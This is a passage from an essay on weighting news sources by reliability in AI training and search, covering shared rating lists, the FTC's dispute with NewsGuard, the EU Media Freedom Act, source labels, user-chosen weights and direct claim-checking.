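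Researchers could measure what the two sides are arguing about by having people with different politics check claims from CNN, The Washington Post, The Federalist and The Epoch Times without knowing which outlet made them. If the outlets had similar error rates, Sanger would have a strong case against the ratings. If the error rates differed as much as the ratings do, the ratings would be justified as measures of reliability, whatever the raters' politics.

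### Newcomers, small languages and shared lists

Weighting tends to help publishers that are already well known. Weights that favored the outlets AI search products already cite most would send those outlets still more readers, and a good new publication might never get enough attention to earn a rating.

This objection applies more strongly to weighting by reputation or track record, which take years to acquire. A new outlet can appoint an independent editor and start publishing corrections in its first week. But if the developer asks for a formal audit, large publishers have staff to handle it, and a local reporter working alone probably doesn't. And if the developer wants years of corrections because those are hard to fake, the newcomer has to wait. Making the signal harder to fake therefore partly conflicts with making it easier for newcomers to earn.

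In a language with few independent sources, such as Uyghur, removing controlled outlets would leave a model with noticeably less text to learn from. A developer could keep their text but reduce its influence only on political topics, since these outlets have little reason to lie about other topics, such as football. The developer could also translate independent reporting from other languages, which would add facts but mostly describe the region as foreigners see it.

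The objection about shared lists applies when many developers use the same ratings. Suppose five models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong.

| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes from a shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 10% |
| All five models wrong | 0.001% of questions | 10% of questions |
| Two models disagree | 18% of questions | Never |

The models are equally accurate in both columns. In the first, a user who asks two of them will sometimes get different answers and know that something needs checking. The models in the second column make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the errors. Goldman similarly argues that agreement among experts in a field is much weaker evidence if they all have the same bias.

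Anthropic mentions a related worry in its constitution, that AI could lead to "a homogenization of views". Models already share many mistakes because they learn from much the same web pages, so a shared list would make an existing problem worse. Developers could use different raters, or publish their source weights so that outsiders can find the errors, though every publisher could then see exactly what to imitate.

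### Governments and reliability ratings

A widely used list is also a political target. In the United States, the dispute has mostly been over advertising. Advertisers use ratings to decide which websites to avoid, and critics say this amounts to a boycott of conservative outlets.

In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded records from NewsGuard about its methods, its communications, and the outlets it had rated since 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. That September, the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on the condition that the combined company not use third-party news ratings. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* reports that this condition was not in the first draft of the order and was added after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, asked the FTC to make the order cover NewsGuard.

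NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, arguing that the agency was violating its right to free speech (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation. On April 17 it told the court that it was closing the investigation (The Washington Times, 2026). It said the investigation was unnecessary after a settlement in which three other advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed not to collude in using ratings to decide where to buy ads. But MediaPost reports that the settlement also bars the companies from considering whether a publication follows "journalistic standards".

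The trial judge refused to block the condition on Omnicom while the case continues, and NewsGuard appealed. The appeals court heard arguments on October 6, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

In a similar case, a judge did block the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the media. The FTC appealed but then settled. Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non Profit Media Matters For America* reports that the agency withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a comparable one.

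None of this stops an AI developer from using NewsGuard's ratings. But a rating company needs customers, and a government that can bar some of them from using its ratings can influence which ratings exist. A developer that depended on a single rating company would be exposed to that pressure too.

Wikipedia has also faced pressure from Congress. In August 2025, Representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace opened an inquiry into alleged attempts to manipulate its articles, and in October Senator Ted Cruz sent the Wikimedia Foundation a letter about ideological bias. DiResta writes that Republicans have demanded the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators and pushed to overturn its rules on sources. A letter from Congress can't change those rules by itself, but it could discourage volunteers, especially those who edit anonymously for their safety, from taking part in decisions about sources.

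The European Union has gone further toward putting editorial governance into law. Since August 8, 2025, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let media outlets declare that they are editorially independent of governments and political parties. The outlets also declare that they disclose their owners, answer to a regulator or a recognized system of self-regulation, and have people review any AI-generated content.

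If a platform accepts an outlet's declaration, it generally has to explain its reasons and give the outlet 24 hours to reply before it suspends the outlet's content or makes it less visible for breaking the platform's rules. The law does not require the platform to rank the outlet higher, and it doesn't cover the training data of language models.

Article 18 shows that a legislature can turn editorial independence into a short list of statements. But outlets make these statements themselves, and a controlled outlet has every reason to call itself independent. A platform can ask the national regulator to confirm part of the declaration, but that is little help where the government controls both the outlet and the regulator. A developer who set weights from these declarations would be relying on promises, which are the easiest part of governance to fake.

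### Labels, user choice and checking claims

A developer could avoid setting weights and just tell the user how a source is run. For example, a chatbot citing a state broadcaster might add that the government appoints the broadcaster's managers. This is easier to defend than a weight of 0.4 because outsiders can check who appoints the managers.

Labels can still be wrong, and one company was able to rewrite the definition behind them in a few days. In April 2023, Twitter labeled the American broadcaster NPR "US state-affiliated media", although its policy had until then named NPR as an example of a publicly funded outlet with editorial independence. Twitter soon changed the label to "government-funded", NPR stopped posting, and Twitter then dropped such labels altogether.

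Labels for users also don't help with pretraining, since an answer from a model's memory usually has no source to label. Even in search products, many people may ignore the labels, as the users in Yang's comparisons seemed to ignore the quality of the outlets cited.

Another option is to let users choose the weights. OpenAI's Model Spec is a partial step towards this. It lets developers and users replace the default objective point of view with another, and acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has done so. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says outside customization must not introduce biases or omissions that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

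The AI search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, suggests what heavily customized sources would look like. In the few hours DiResta spent with it, it cited Time once and otherwise cited outlets such as Fox News, Just the News, The Epoch Times and The Washington Times. Yet when she asked whether the 2020 election had been stolen, it answered no, because the Fox articles it relied on acknowledged that it hadn't been.

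Fox had good reason to be careful, since in 2023 it paid about $787 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims about voting machines in that election. Even a politically narrow list can therefore get a fact right if someone outside the newsroom can make one of its members pay for errors. But few falsehoods are about a company that can afford to sue, so this protection is patchy.

User choice is also possible only in retrieval, because a developer can't pretrain a separate model for every set of political preferences. Most people would probably keep the default settings, so somebody would still have to choose the defaults.

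A note in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, appears only if contributors with different perspectives agree that it should. A developer could require the same kind of agreement before changing a source's default weight. This would make it harder for one political side to control the weights, but it would leave many disputed sources without a rating, and people who disagree about politics can still share a mistake.

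The last alternative is to check the claims and pay less attention to who published them. This gets more attractive as models get better at following footnotes, comparing documents and repeating calculations. It is already practical for a single question, since five retrieved pages contain only a few claims that matter to the answer.

Checking claims is much harder in pretraining because of the amount of text. If a collection of 15 trillion tokens has one checkable claim in every 50 tokens, it contains 300 billion claims. At a tenth of a cent each, checking them all would cost $300 million. A developer might instead check a sample of claims from each source, but that would give the source a track record, which is another basis for weighting it.

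A model can confirm that a journal retracted a paper or that a column of figures adds up, but it can't confirm claims such as a newspaper's report of what a minister told one reporter in private. The more claims models can check directly, the less they need information about publishers, but they would still need it to assess a report like that one.
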